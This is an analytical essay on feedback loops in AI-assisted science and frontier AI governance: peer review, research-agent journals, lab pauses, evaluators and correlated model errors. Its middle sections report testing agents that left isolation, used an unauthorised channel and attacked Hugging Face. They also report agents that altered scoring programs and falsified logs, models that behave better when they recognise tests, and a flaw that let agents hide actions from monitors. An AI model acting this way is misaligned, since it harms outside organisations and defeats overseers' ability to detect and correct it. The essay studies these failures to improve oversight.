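According to Törnberg, emerging evidence shows that AI can increase scientific output while narrowing what scientists explore and putting more pressure on peer review. He cites a 2026 study in *Nature* by Hao and colleagues, who found that AI tools increase scientists' impact but narrow science's focus. This matters because Polanyi's kind of coordination depends on independent initiatives. If everyone's tools work best on the same few problems, scientists can adjust to one another perfectly and still neglect other problems.

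Reviewers' workload grows with the number of papers per scientist. Suppose each scientist writes two papers a year and every paper needs three reviews. Each scientist then has to write six reviews a year. If AI doubles the number of papers, each has to write twelve. If they still write only six, the average paper gets one and a half reviews.

AI could write the missing reviews. King and Worthington claim in a working paper, which Törnberg also cites, that AI reviews of articles are better than the best human peer review. But if one model reviewed every paper, authors could test their drafts on it and revise them until they passed, and a favourable review would no longer be good evidence of a paper's quality. The SCORE programme tested three automated systems on a related task, predicting which results would replicate, and none was consistently effective (Center for Open Science). The programme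 began in 2019, so newer models may do better.

AI agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves, can now also do the research. Törnberg cites agents that search the literature, form hypotheses, analyse data and write the manuscript. Others have generated and tested hypotheses in experimental biology or operated scientific instruments. Two initiatives, Agents4Science and aiXiv, have used agents as both authors and reviewers. Törnberg thinks these trials show that agents can take on familiar scientific roles, but do not show which rules should govern them.

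AI could help careful laboratories by making rigorous work faster, but Smaldino and McElreath's model suggests that, without new rules, this would not remove the advantage of careless methods. Even if AI made careful work as fast as careless work, so that all three laboratories in the table completed 1,000 studies, the most careless one would still publish 5.4 times as many papers as the most careful, because it would get more positive results.

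Copying is also much easier with agents. In the model, one laboratory in a hundred is new at each step, and in real science a student takes years to set up a new laboratory. A company that runs research agents could replace them all overnight with copies of the one that publishes most. Methods could then deteriorate much faster than replication and retraction now work.

### Törnberg's seven principles

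Törnberg argues that populations of research agents need institutions of their own, because the existing ones rely on things that agents lack, such as lasting reputations and a limit on how much one author can write. He proposes seven principles:

1. Those who submit work must also review. The operators who run the agents earn credits for adequate reviews and spend them on submissions.
2. Editors keep their authority only while their record is good, and authors can appeal to someone independent.
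3. Journals judge whether the evidence supports a claim separately from how important the claim is. They publish sound replications and negative results, and use importance only to rank them.
4. Reviewers come from different operators and, where possible, different model families, since copies of one model can share the same errors. They record their verdicts before seeing each other's.
5. Publication is provisional. Agents earn rewards for replications and well-founded challenges, and the journal links each correction to later work that depends on the claim.
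6. People set the research goals and the acceptable risks, and the agents choose how to pursue the goals.
7. People compare different rules by experiment and revise them.

With credits, the supply of reviews grows in proportion to submissions. If submitting a paper requires three credits and a review earns one, an operator who submits ten times as many papers must provide ten times as many reviews. But a credit for each review rewards quantity, and operators could trade favourable reviews. Törnberg suggests reviewing the reviews, which would catch some of this but require more reviewing.

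The model indirectly supports publishing negative results. If journals published every study regardless of its result, the most careless laboratory in the table would publish only 1.6 times as many papers as the most careful one, down from 8.7 times. The remaining difference would come entirely from speed. The case for rewarding replication is weaker. Törnberg cites Smaldino and McElreath in support of it, but in their model the reward didn't preserve careful methods.

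Törnberg reports no tests of the principles. He designed and runs MoltJournal, a journal for research agents that applies the first five, records its decisions in a public log and makes a human or organisational operator answerable for each agent. The journal shows that these rules can be implemented in software, but not that they catch more errors than the usual rules do. To test this, he proposes giving matched groups of agents the same tasks under different rules. Some manuscripts would contain known errors, so researchers could count how many each set of rules lets through.

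## Frontier AI laboratories: evaluations, thresholds and pauses

A company that builds frontier AI models, the most capable of their day, has much less time to find a fault than a journal, which can retract a false paper years after printing it. In 2026, several models broke into other organisations' computers while their makers were still testing them.

A frontier AI laboratory has two feedback loops. In the growth loop, the company spends revenue on computing power to build better models, which bring in more revenue. In the safety loop, it tests its models and adds safeguards or holds the models back when the results look dangerous. The growth loop is positive feedback, and the safety loop should supply the negative feedback that limits it.

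### The growth loop

Anthropic's revenue was running at more than $65 billion a year by the end of July, according to one unnamed source in Reuters' *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion* (2026). *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that the company signed agreements for up to $517 billion of computing power in the eleven months to August. That is about eight years of revenue at the July rate. Much of the spending is years away, so Anthropic is relying on later models to earn the money or on investors to supply it. Its stock-market listing in November raised $81.3 billion, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026).

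Better models also do more of the research behind the next ones. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), wrote that AI had advanced drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly for this reason. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, the company estimated that its model Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings behind these estimates.

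Even if the figure is right, it implies a modest speed-up so far. If AI did its 26% of the work instantly and people took as long as before on the other 74%, research would go about 1.35 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.74). If AI did 90%, research would go ten times as fast, so most of the gain would come only once AI did most of the work.

Whether the acceleration sustains itself also depends on how much harder each new generation is to build:

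time to the next generation = work required ÷ research speed

Suppose one generation took 12 months and each new one needs 1.5 times as much work as the last. If each model makes research 1.3 times faster, the next generation takes nearly 14 months, and progress slows down. If each model doubles the speed of research, the next generation takes 9 months and the one after that takes under 7. If this pattern continued forever, infinitely many generations would fit into four years, so something else, such as a shortage of chips, would have to limit the pace before then.

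Public measurements show little sign of a runaway so far. The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into one index, on which the best model scored 150 points in August 2025 and 167 in September 2026. This is about 16 points a year, compared with 14 a year since September 2024. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents the research questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results.

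But the index covers only released models, so it would miss any recent acceleration inside the laboratories. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) reports claims by OpenAI and Anthropic staff that their unreleased models outperform everything on the market in mathematics, science and AI research, and are harder to control. At the end of November, Amodei still wrote that AI could not yet build its own successor but might soon be able to.

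### The safety loop

A laboratory detects danger in two ways, through evaluations and monitoring. Evaluations test what a model can do, such as finding security flaws, and how it behaves. Monitoring tracks what the model does while it works. Often a second AI model does the monitoring by reading the first model's actions and its chain of thought, the notes it writes while working through a problem.

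Laboratories then use written thresholds to decide how to respond. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, for example, defines a "Critical" level of cybersecurity ability at which the company must have stronger safeguards. In August 2026, preliminary tests suggested that a coming model, Astra, might reach that level. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives this finding and an attack by OpenAI's own agents as the two reasons for slowing the company's work.

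The controlled variable is roughly the gap between the harm a model could do and the harm its safeguards can prevent. The growth loop keeps widening this gap. The two loops also compete for engineers and chips, so each correction slows the company's growth somewhat. But the safety loop depends on the growth loop, because revenue pays for the safeguards and better models work better as monitors.

### The attack on Hugging Face

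In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI had meant the agents to work in isolation, and no one there had told them to attack. According to Törnberg, about 1,200 of them communicated through an unauthorised channel and about 700 took part in the intrusion.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes what its staff knew beforehand. In late May one team saw an agent using the channel and agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. On-call staff traced it to the agents' messages but decided the evaluation didn't need to stop, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). On 4 July the agents overloaded an internal software service, and it failed. Security staff opened an incident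 the next day, removed some of the agents' access and rebuilt the service. The evaluations then resumed, and by 8 July the agents had a new channel.

This response was quick, but it mainly fixed the service failure. The people in charge didn't realise what the agents' messages meant, although another team had seen such messages in May. OpenAI had a sensor that reported broken servers directly to someone who could repair them, but it had no equally reliable route for reports that agents were ignoring their limits.

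The attack took place from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face noticed it before OpenAI did. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that Hugging Face detected an intrusion about a week before OpenAI's announcement of 21 July. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI began to investigate only on 19 July, after an alert about one of its own systems, and connected the activity to Hugging Face the next day. Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026) adds that when OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke the credentials involved, Hugging Face had already done so.

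*OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported on 18 August that OpenAI had paused training and moved resources to safety. The pause covered reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good results, for models that OpenAI planned to release. OpenAI later wrote in *Path to Astra* that its largest planned training run had stayed on hold until 28 August.

| From | To | Delay |
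|---|---|---|
| OpenAI team sees the first signs, late May | OpenAI begins the investigation that uncovers the attack, 19 July | 7 to 8 weeks |
| Monitoring alert, 27 June | The same investigation | 22 days |
| Attack begins, 11 July | Hugging Face detects it, about 14 July | about 3 days |
| Attack begins, 11 July | Hugging Face discloses it, 16 July | 5 days |
| Attack begins, 11 July | OpenAI traces it to its agents, 20 July | 9 days |
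| OpenAI traces the attack, 20 July | OpenAI announces the training pause, 18 August | 29 days |
| Pause announced, 18 August | Largest training run goes ahead, 28 August | 10 days |

OpenAI took three times as long to trace the attack as the agents took to carry it out. No adjustment made after 20 July could have limited the damage, so the delays that matter are those before 11 July. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. It had such monitors at the time but did not run them on these evaluations. The estimate may be too optimistic, because OpenAI used what it learned from the attack to make its monitors better at recognising such behaviour.

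The alert of 27 June reached people who could have acted, but they judged it harmless. OpenAI now requires staff to pause the activity after the most severe alerts unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert was false. This will probably stop some harmless tests, but stopping a test does far less harm than an attack on another company.

Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety research groups, to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. The public therefore relies mainly on OpenAI's own account of the missed warnings in May and June and the discovery on 19 July.

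### From September to December

On 20 September, another OpenAI research model gained limited internet access through a configuration error. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, OpenAI resumed training on 1 October. The pause must therefore have begun on the day of the incident. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its test environments, and they found flaws that the company then repaired.

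OpenAI also delayed a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, on 28 September. The model had become more persistent in completing tasks. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". A successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out on 17 November.

The loop had therefore become much faster, but it is less clear whether it had become reliable. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood had found several new weaknesses during a pilot review earlier in the year, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told the two groups that it had repaired every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this. OpenAI had also informed more than 100 organisations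 about unauthorised activity by its agents.

Other laboratories found similar incidents once they looked. OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search about 141,000 records of its own evaluations, which nobody had previously checked for such incidents. It found three cases, later four, in which Claude had gained access to real organisations' systems. In September, after an inquiry by The Wall Street Journal, Google disclosed that its Gemini model had broken into three companies in May.

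On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the start of its next model's pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of training, from November to January. He wrote that no safety incident had caused the delay, and that the company would extend it if security had not improved enough by January. More than 100 employees were moving from capabilities work to safety and security.

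### Evaluations that lose their range

METR rates AI models by their time horizon, which is the time a skilled person would need for a task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), METR put the horizon of an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and warned that its current tasks cannot give reliable values above that. A model with a true horizon of 20 hours might therefore look much like one with a horizon of 200 hours. METR can write longer tasks, but timing a month-long task may require someone to spend a month on it, and a better model may arrive in the meantime.

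Models can also behave differently when they recognise a test. Suppose a model breaks its instructions in 5% of real tasks. If it recognises 80% of tests and behaves perfectly in those, testers will measure a rate of 1%. If the next model recognises 96% of tests, they will measure 0.2% and might report a fivefold improvement, although behaviour in real use hasn't changed.

The agents in July thought a great deal about how the evaluation would score them. According to OpenAI, most already had the correct answer to their task but wrongly believed that the scoring program would also check how they had found it. They continued the attack, which did not improve their scores. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite a United Nations scientific panel's finding that agents altered a scoring program and falsified their own activity logs. An institution that relies on such logs needs a system separate from the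 agents to write them.

Monitors that read a model's chain of thought work only while it is readable and accurately reflects the model's reasoning. The July notes that OpenAI published are clipped but clear, and some include explicit doubts about whether the attack is allowed. Chains of thought may not stay this easy to monitor. OpenAI has said that models become harder to monitor as they become more capable, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

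The public also learns about evaluations from reports that the laboratories write themselves. Anthropic's reports run to hundreds of pages, but *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) quotes Amodei's admission that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit".

### Moving the threshold

AI laboratories set their own thresholds and can change them. Anthropic did so in February 2026 with a new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which links its models' abilities to the safeguards they require. Semafor reported that the company had dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors (*Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, 2026).

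Under the old rule, the response depended on the model and its safeguards. Under the new one, it also depends on how well other companies are doing, which doesn't affect whether the model is safe. Anthropic defends the change by arguing that stopping alone would give the lead to less careful companies. But if a control loop's goal is relaxed whenever correction becomes burdensome, the loop will never show a large error. One way to tell a reasonable revision from a convenient one is to check whether the company changed the rule before or after it knew which models the rule would stop.

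Anthropic later did more than its new policy required. It delayed its next model in November without making the delay conditional on its rivals. The delay was voluntary, however, and techtrenches.dev's *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that Anthropic alone decides when the work is good enough to continue.

### Why one company's brake is weak

If the leading laboratory pauses and its rivals continue at the same speed, then

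delay in the best available AI = the smaller of the pause and the lead

If a company with a two-month lead pauses for six weeks, it delays the frontier by six weeks and keeps a lead of about two weeks. If it pauses for four months, it delays the frontier by only two months, because after that a rival has the best model. A pause by a company that isn't ahead doesn't delay the frontier. Rivals that learn from the leader's published work may also slow down when it pauses, so this calculation can understate the effect.

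A pause still prevents accidents at the company that pauses. OpenAI's agents could not have attacked anyone while they were switched off. But the company bears all the disadvantages and shares any other benefit with its rivals. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had probably given up much of a several-month lead by holding back its Mythos model from February to June. OpenAI said that its September pause came at a "real competitive cost", and that it doesn't know whether other laboratories follow comparable standards. Anthropic's investors and long contracts for computing power also make a long pause harder.

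Amodei believes that a careful company can lead others to become more careful. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he recalls asking new recruits to tell the companies they had turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had persuaded them. After a few such messages, he writes, those companies almost always became more interested in the practice. He calls this a "race to the top" and admits that it works best for the leading company, whose progress also speeds up the field. Zvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic's example therefore draws rivals into a race on capabilities as well as safety, and that even the "top" is far from adequate.

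### Evaluators, supervisors and auditors

In September Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's, so they can check whether the company keeps its promises. OpenAI soon made the same commitment, and Anthropic has since begun working with such evaluators. Evaluators with this access could have told the public about the signs in May, which the later outside review didn't cover.

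Amodei compares evaluators of frontier AI to the supervisors who work inside banks. Rosenbacke and colleagues reply that bank supervisors have three things these evaluators lack: pay that the bank can't withhold after a disagreement, the ability to escalate from questions to warnings to orders, and ultimately the power to stop the bank from doing something. Rosenbacke and colleagues want the laboratories to pay into a common fund for supervisors, who could halt a very large training run, the release of a very capable model or the use of agents outside a closed environment.

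They concede that such powers achieve nothing if nobody uses them. Switzerland's financial regulator had worried about Credit Suisse for years before the bank collapsed in 2023, but never used its strongest power. The staff on call at OpenAI on 27 June could also have stopped the evaluation. A supervisor would have done better only if it had understood the alert better or needed less evidence to act.

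Another proposal is for outside auditors to examine a company's controls at intervals. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which the heads of six companies signed with President Trump on 29 September, provides for an external auditor. The Associated Press (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, describes the accord as voluntary. Although an annual audit can find controls that a company has documented but not implemented, it won't stop an attack that lasts three days.

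### Agreed limits on pace

Amodei wants Congress to require every American laboratory to assess risks before training a model and before using it internally. His proposed law would let a regulator block models that lack adequate safeguards. It would also make a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build later ones. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version of this wait, with exceptions for safety and security work.

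The effect of waiting depends on how often new models arrive. If a laboratory finished a much better model every 120 days, a wait of 60 to 90 days would keep its research on the older model for half to three-quarters of the time, compared with only 12% for a 14-day wait. The rule would weaken the growth loop where models help build models, but it requires someone to decide what counts as safety work, and Anthropic currently does this itself.

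Hours after Amodei's essay, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed limits on how far AI may surpass people. A laboratory would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before crossing each threshold. The company wants to base the thresholds partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If a model gives the successive pieces of a text the probabilities p₁ to pₙ, then

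perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

Lower perplexity means better prediction, but the figures are hard to compare between laboratories, partly because models divide text in different ways. Suppose two models each give a word a probability of 1/16. The model that treats the word as one piece has a perplexity of 16, while the one that splits it into two pieces with probabilities of 1/4 each has a perplexity of 4, although it predicts the word no better.

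Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* notes that the measure also misses gains from step-by-step reasoning, and that outsiders can't verify OpenAI's figures. The proposal doesn't specify who would check the limits or what would happen to a company that broke them. It would therefore give the industry a shared goal but leave sensing and correction to each company.

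### Time to build and time to check

Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a practice that one laboratory could adopt alone. For each new generation of models, the laboratory would publish the time from the start of training until the models were ready for release, and the time an independent team took to complete a review whose scope was fixed in advance.

Suppose a laboratory finishes a new generation of its model every four months, and one team reviews the generations in order, taking six months for each. The review of the first generation ends six months after the model is ready. The review of the fifth ends 14 months after that model is ready, when the laboratory has already finished three newer generations. Rosenbacke and colleagues call such a backlog of unanswered questions "review debt". More reviewers could reduce it, unless they need the findings on one generation before they can judge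 the next.

They don't claim that checking must take less time than building, since the length of a review doesn't determine its quality. Each laboratory should therefore also publish a rule stating what it must finish checking before it takes the next step. A laboratory could still game these measures by starting the building clock late or by defining the review so narrowly that it always ends on time, so they eventually want an independent supervisor to keep both clocks.

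The attack on Hugging Face shows why the second number matters. OpenAI staff saw signs in May but didn't grasp their significance until July, even with full access to their own systems. Still, no laboratory has tried the proposal. Drawing on fifty older mechanisms, such as the football referee and the trading halt, Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that lasting controls usually begin as one small rule. Rules like these are famous because they survived, so they can't show how many other small rules never became lasting controls.

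### The case against slowing down

Slowing down delays any good the models would do. Amodei points out that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If AI speeds up medical research as much as he expects, people will die because of each month of delay, although nobody will be able to identify them.

A pause may also leave defenders worse equipped. OpenAI expects that other models, including some that anyone can download, will soon match the abilities its agents showed in July. A company that delays its own models doesn't stop the others, and good models can help repair software before attackers exploit it. In September, OpenAI's agents were testing the company's defences when they found a serious flaw in a widely used data-compression program, whose developers then released a fix. The same reasoning applies between countries. Amodei opposes a full stop partly because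 he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

Some critics distrust the motives of companies that ask for rules. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic in 2025 of using fear to get regulation that would protect it from competitors. The economist Alex Tabarrok answers that companies usually capture regulators slowly and in private, whereas the debate about AI is public. Each could be right about some rules. An expensive licence would be hard for a small company to afford, but a waiting period for only the most capable models would mostly restrict the leading companies.

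The value of a pause also depends on what a company does with the extra time. Amodei thought a pause made little sense in 2023 because models were then too weak to reveal much about the dangers of later ones. He now thinks an extra year or two of research on current models could greatly reduce the risk. OpenAI used the 11 days in September to find and repair real flaws, which supports his view a little. But this doesn't show whether a year would bring similar progress on the harder problem of making models follow their instructions when nobody is checking.

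Anthropic's present delay could provide better evidence, but outsiders haven't seen the original start date or the list of work that has to be done before training begins. The company could let its embedded evaluators publish both, along with what it achieved in the extra weeks and the date training begins.

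## What changes when AI senses, decides or acts

Most organisations that use AI add someone else's model to a loop they already have, and will never train a frontier model themselves. The model may read applications, decide on them or send out payments, and each use changes a different part of the loop.

### Markets, bureaucracies and machines

Danzig (2022), in *Machines, Bureaucracies, and Markets as Artificial Intelligences*, argues that markets and bureaucracies are forms of artificial intelligence that people built before they had computers. Both can process more information than one mind could because they reduce the world to narrow inputs, such as prices or the boxes on a form. A machine-learning system does the same with pixels or pieces of text. All three then find patterns without needing to know the causes.

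Markets, bureaucracies and machines get their data in different ways. In Danzig's words, "markets seduce, bureaucracies command, and machines scavenge". A trader who expects a frost can profit by buying wheat early, and his purchase reveals what he expects. A tax office orders people to file a return. Machine-learning systems could not pay or compel anyone to provide data, so their designers simulated data or used what others had collected for other purposes.

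Danzig calls bureaucracies, markets and machine intelligence an ecosystem because they exchange and compete for data, and change one another. Google's search engine, for example, made it possible to sell users' attention to advertisers, and the resulting market attracted regulators. Agencies that guard their records limit the data available to train models. Danzig concludes that the most pressing worries are about how bureaucracies and markets use machine intelligence, and that society will have to regulate all three together. If a lender's model unfairly rejects some applicants, replacing the model may achieve little while the lender still profits from rejecting them.

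Part of the comparison is out of date. Danzig wrote in 2022 that machines only matched patterns and depended on others for data, but AI agents can now search for data themselves, with or without permission, as the attack on Hugging Face showed.

### Sensing more, and sensing other models

A model can read every file, including those that an inspector with time for only 50 a day would have to skip. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI systems. The best system found 71 of the errors, and together they found 93. The seven that every system missed were places where Litvak had deleted information from a paper. An office that automates its reading may therefore be quick to notice a contradiction in a file but fail to notice a missing document. Litvak didn't count false alarms, and real errors may be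 harder or easier to find than planted ones.

Cheap sensing becomes less reliable when the text comes from other models. Suppose that one document in 1,000 mentions a rare side effect of a drug, and that a model learns this proportion exactly. The model writes 1,000 new documents, and the next model trains only on those. The chance that none of them mentions the side effect is

0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 37%

If the side effect is missing, no later model in the chain can learn about it. After ten such generations, the chance that it has disappeared is about 84%. Common facts survive much longer, so the text may still look normal to most readers.

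If people write half of each new set of documents, the side effect can still drop out of one generation, but it returns as soon as a person mentions it again. Fresh human data helps here, as it does in other retraining loops. In this example, nobody checks the text. If a model writes computer programs and the developer keeps only those that run correctly, the test adds information that the model didn't have.

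The same problem can arise inside one office. If a model learns from case notes that an earlier model wrote, it uses the earlier model's guesses as evidence. The office could distinguish those guesses from actual evidence by recording which notes a person wrote and keeping the original documents.

### Deciding faster and more alike

A model can decide a case in seconds, and it usually treats similar files more consistently than a hundred clerks would. This removes unfair differences between clerks' decisions, but also a way of finding mistakes. Two neighbours who get different answers to the same application have a reason to complain, but they may never suspect a mistake if they both get the same wrong answer.

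Uniform decisions also leave people with fewer second chances. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) simulated a labour market in which up to 20 firms each interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same kind of job. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, 0.3% of applicants (0.75²⁰) would get no interview. If all the firms used the same model, 75% would get none. When each firm picked a model at random from a varied set, about 20% still got none.

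Some of those applicants were probably unsuitable for the job, so the 20% isn't an error rate. Kim and colleagues also cite an argument that uniform hiring can help applicants on average, since firms fill about the same number of posts and applicants who get offers have more to choose from. Applicants rejected by every firm are still worse off.

The models also made similar mistakes. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. Mistakes tended to be more similar between models from the same company, and between more accurate models even when they came from different companies. An agency that buys its second model from another supplier may therefore get less protection than it expects, and that protection could shrink as models improve.

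### What a majority vote gains

Suppose nine models each answer 70% of yes-or-no questions correctly. If their mistakes are independent, a majority vote is right 90% of the time. But some questions may mislead most of the models. Say that each model is right 90% of the time on two-thirds of the questions and 30% of the time on the rest, which still averages 70%. A majority vote is then right on 99.9% of the first group but only 9.9% of the second:

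⅔ × 99.9% + ⅓ × 9.9% ≈ 70%

The vote is no better than a single model. With 99 models it would be slightly worse, at 67%, because the majority would be wrong on nearly every misleading question.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measures this loss with a formula from survey statistics. For k voters whose errors have an average correlation of φ,

effective votes = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1)φ)

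In the example, φ is 0.38, so nine votes are worth about 2.2 independent votes. Kohli found almost the same in practice. Nine models from seven developers judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The answer that most of 100 people had given counted as correct. The correlation was 0.39, which made the nine votes worth 2.18 independent ones. Adding more similar models could not raise the total above about 2.6.

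The panel was right on 72.0% of the questions, and the best single model on 71.8%. Voters with the same individual accuracy but independent errors would have reached about 94%. All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 questions, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. More sophisticated voting methods recovered at most 11% of this lost accuracy. Newer models have overtaken the ones Kohli tested, and people disagree about the answers to many of the questions, so some of the answers counted as errors are debatable.

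Results on other tasks are mixed. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a vote among 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best model, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. In *SynthAVE* (2026), which used AI to label products for online shops, 21 judges were equivalent to only about 2.6 independent ones, but together they still did better than any one of them. A panel also helps a buyer who doesn't yet know which model is best.

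Combining Litvak's AI reviewers helped more because an error counted as found if any of them reported it, so the majority couldn't overrule the one reviewer that was right. But false alarms add up in the same way, and someone has to check each one.

### Better models or better rules

A group of AI agents can have all the information it needs between them and still give a wrong answer. Han (2026), in *When Do Institutions Beat Intelligence?*, tested whether such a group gains more from a stronger model or from better rules. Han describes an institution as a set of rules with four parts:

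1. ρ, who may see and report which information
2. V, which reports count as evidence
3. U, how new evidence changes the shared record
4. Φ, how the decision-maker sees that record

In a benefits office, ρ determines which clerk can open a file, and V determines whether a bank statement proves someone's income. U replaces last month's payslip with this month's, and Φ is the summary page that the person who decides the case will read. Together they give

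new record = U(old record, V(reports))

and the decision-maker acts on Φ(new record).

One experiment divided the clues to a puzzle among several agents. Each puzzle had 12 possible answers and 16 cards with one clue each, such as that the answer is neither K nor E. Four agents, running on a small model with 8 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), received four cards each and copied them into a standard format. The rules checked every copy against the card and put the correct ones into a single table, and the same model then chose an answer in a separate call. Accuracy was 0.58 higher than that of a model with 70 billion parameters that had the same cards and number of calls but no such rules. When only three agents received two cards each, the small model's accuracy fell from 1.00 to 0.26, because no table contained all the clues it needed.

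In another experiment, several reports repeated the same misleading clue. Voting and debate did not correct the error because the reports agreed. Rules that checked each report against the original record gave the small model an advantage of 0.68 over the large one. Checking only each report's format was much less useful. In a separate test, checking the content as well raised accuracy by 0.50.

These rules worked so well partly because they could compare every report with the original. China's grain planners had no such original to check harvest reports against. In Han's simulation of reporters programmed to be dishonest, auditing 10% of reports raised accuracy from 0.265 to 0.535, but penalties of any size had no effect when an audit couldn't establish whether a report was false. When Han used real language models instead, they reported honestly in all 2,400 decisions, so the experiment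 couldn't show whether audits would change a dishonest model's behaviour.

A strong model can also make rules unnecessary. In three settings where the raw records contained everything the rules would have worked out, valid rules helped Claude Sonnet 4.6 no more than broken ones did. Valid rules still helped Gemini 2.5 Pro somewhat and DeepSeek V3.2 a lot, so an agency should retest its rules when it changes models. But it can't expect a better model to replace rules that supply missing evidence, because the model can't recover that evidence by reasoning.

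All this comes from artificial tasks, mostly with a few dozen trials each. The two systems made the same number of calls, but Han did not match their running costs or the work of setting up the rules.

### Acting continuously

When an AI agent acts all day, people can't approve every step. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes three roles for people: those in the loop approve each decision, those on the loop step in when something looks wrong, and those over the loop set objectives and review overall results. Unless people are in the loop, most actions take effect before anyone looks at them, and people review only a sample.

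Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions a day, five of them harmful, and reviewers check 200 at random. The sample has about a 10% chance of including any of the five. Even reviewers who recognise every harmful action they see will take about ten days, on average, to find the first one, and by then the agent will have taken about 50. Sampling is a good way to estimate how often an agent makes common mistakes, but a poor way to stop a rare and serious one. An office therefore needs to check actions that nobody can undo, such as deleting records, before the agent takes them.

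A second model can help by flagging suspicious cases, but people still need to check some of the cases it doesn't flag. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated checks on American food benefits. When reviewers checked only the cases the AI flagged, 17 to 21 jurisdictions met the target for payment errors, depending on how many detectable errors the AI caught. When reviewers also carried out ordinary checks, 25 to 27 did. Ordinary checks can find kinds of error that the AI can't detect.

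Reviewers also have to decide how thoroughly to check each case. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), an AI reviewer checked AI-written drafts about companies' accounts by looking up one line at a time. It caught 32% of planted errors with one lookup, 48% with three and all of them with nine. Nine lookups on one faulty draft would therefore find one error, while one lookup on each of nine faulty drafts would find about three. Brief checks on many drafts find more errors for the same effort, but miss about two-thirds of the errors in those drafts. The experiment tested one model and provides no direct evidence about people.

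### Whether people catch the errors

People often miss errors in AI output, even after training. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI worked through six invented cases. They could consult GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. Some, chosen at random, received correct advice, and the others received advice with serious planted errors. NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% consulted the model and that the group with flawed advice did significantly worse.

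Under the European Union's AI Act, people who oversee high-risk systems should remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on the output. The trial suggests that a course alone won't ensure they catch the systems' mistakes.

*EduPanel* (2026) measured how often experts caught errors deliberately added to an AI system's ratings of teaching videos. The experts caught 44% of the errors and objected to 10% of the correct ratings. They caught 55% of four-point errors but only 29% of two-point errors. At a catch rate of 44%, the reviewers of the agent with 10,000 daily actions would take about 23 days to find the first harmful action.

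In *EduPanel*, experts rarely changed their own ratings after seeing the AI's, and adopted a correct AI rating only 16% of the time. Asking people to record a judgement before they see the AI's output may therefore protect them from bad advice, but it also leads them to disregard good advice.

Experience seems to make people less susceptible to AI suggestions. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation of breast imaging with 20 trainee radiologists, found that more advanced trainees were much less susceptible, although the sample was very small. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an older study in which 27 radiologists saw suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. If an office gives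 routine cases to AI, its staff may have fewer chances to gain this experience.

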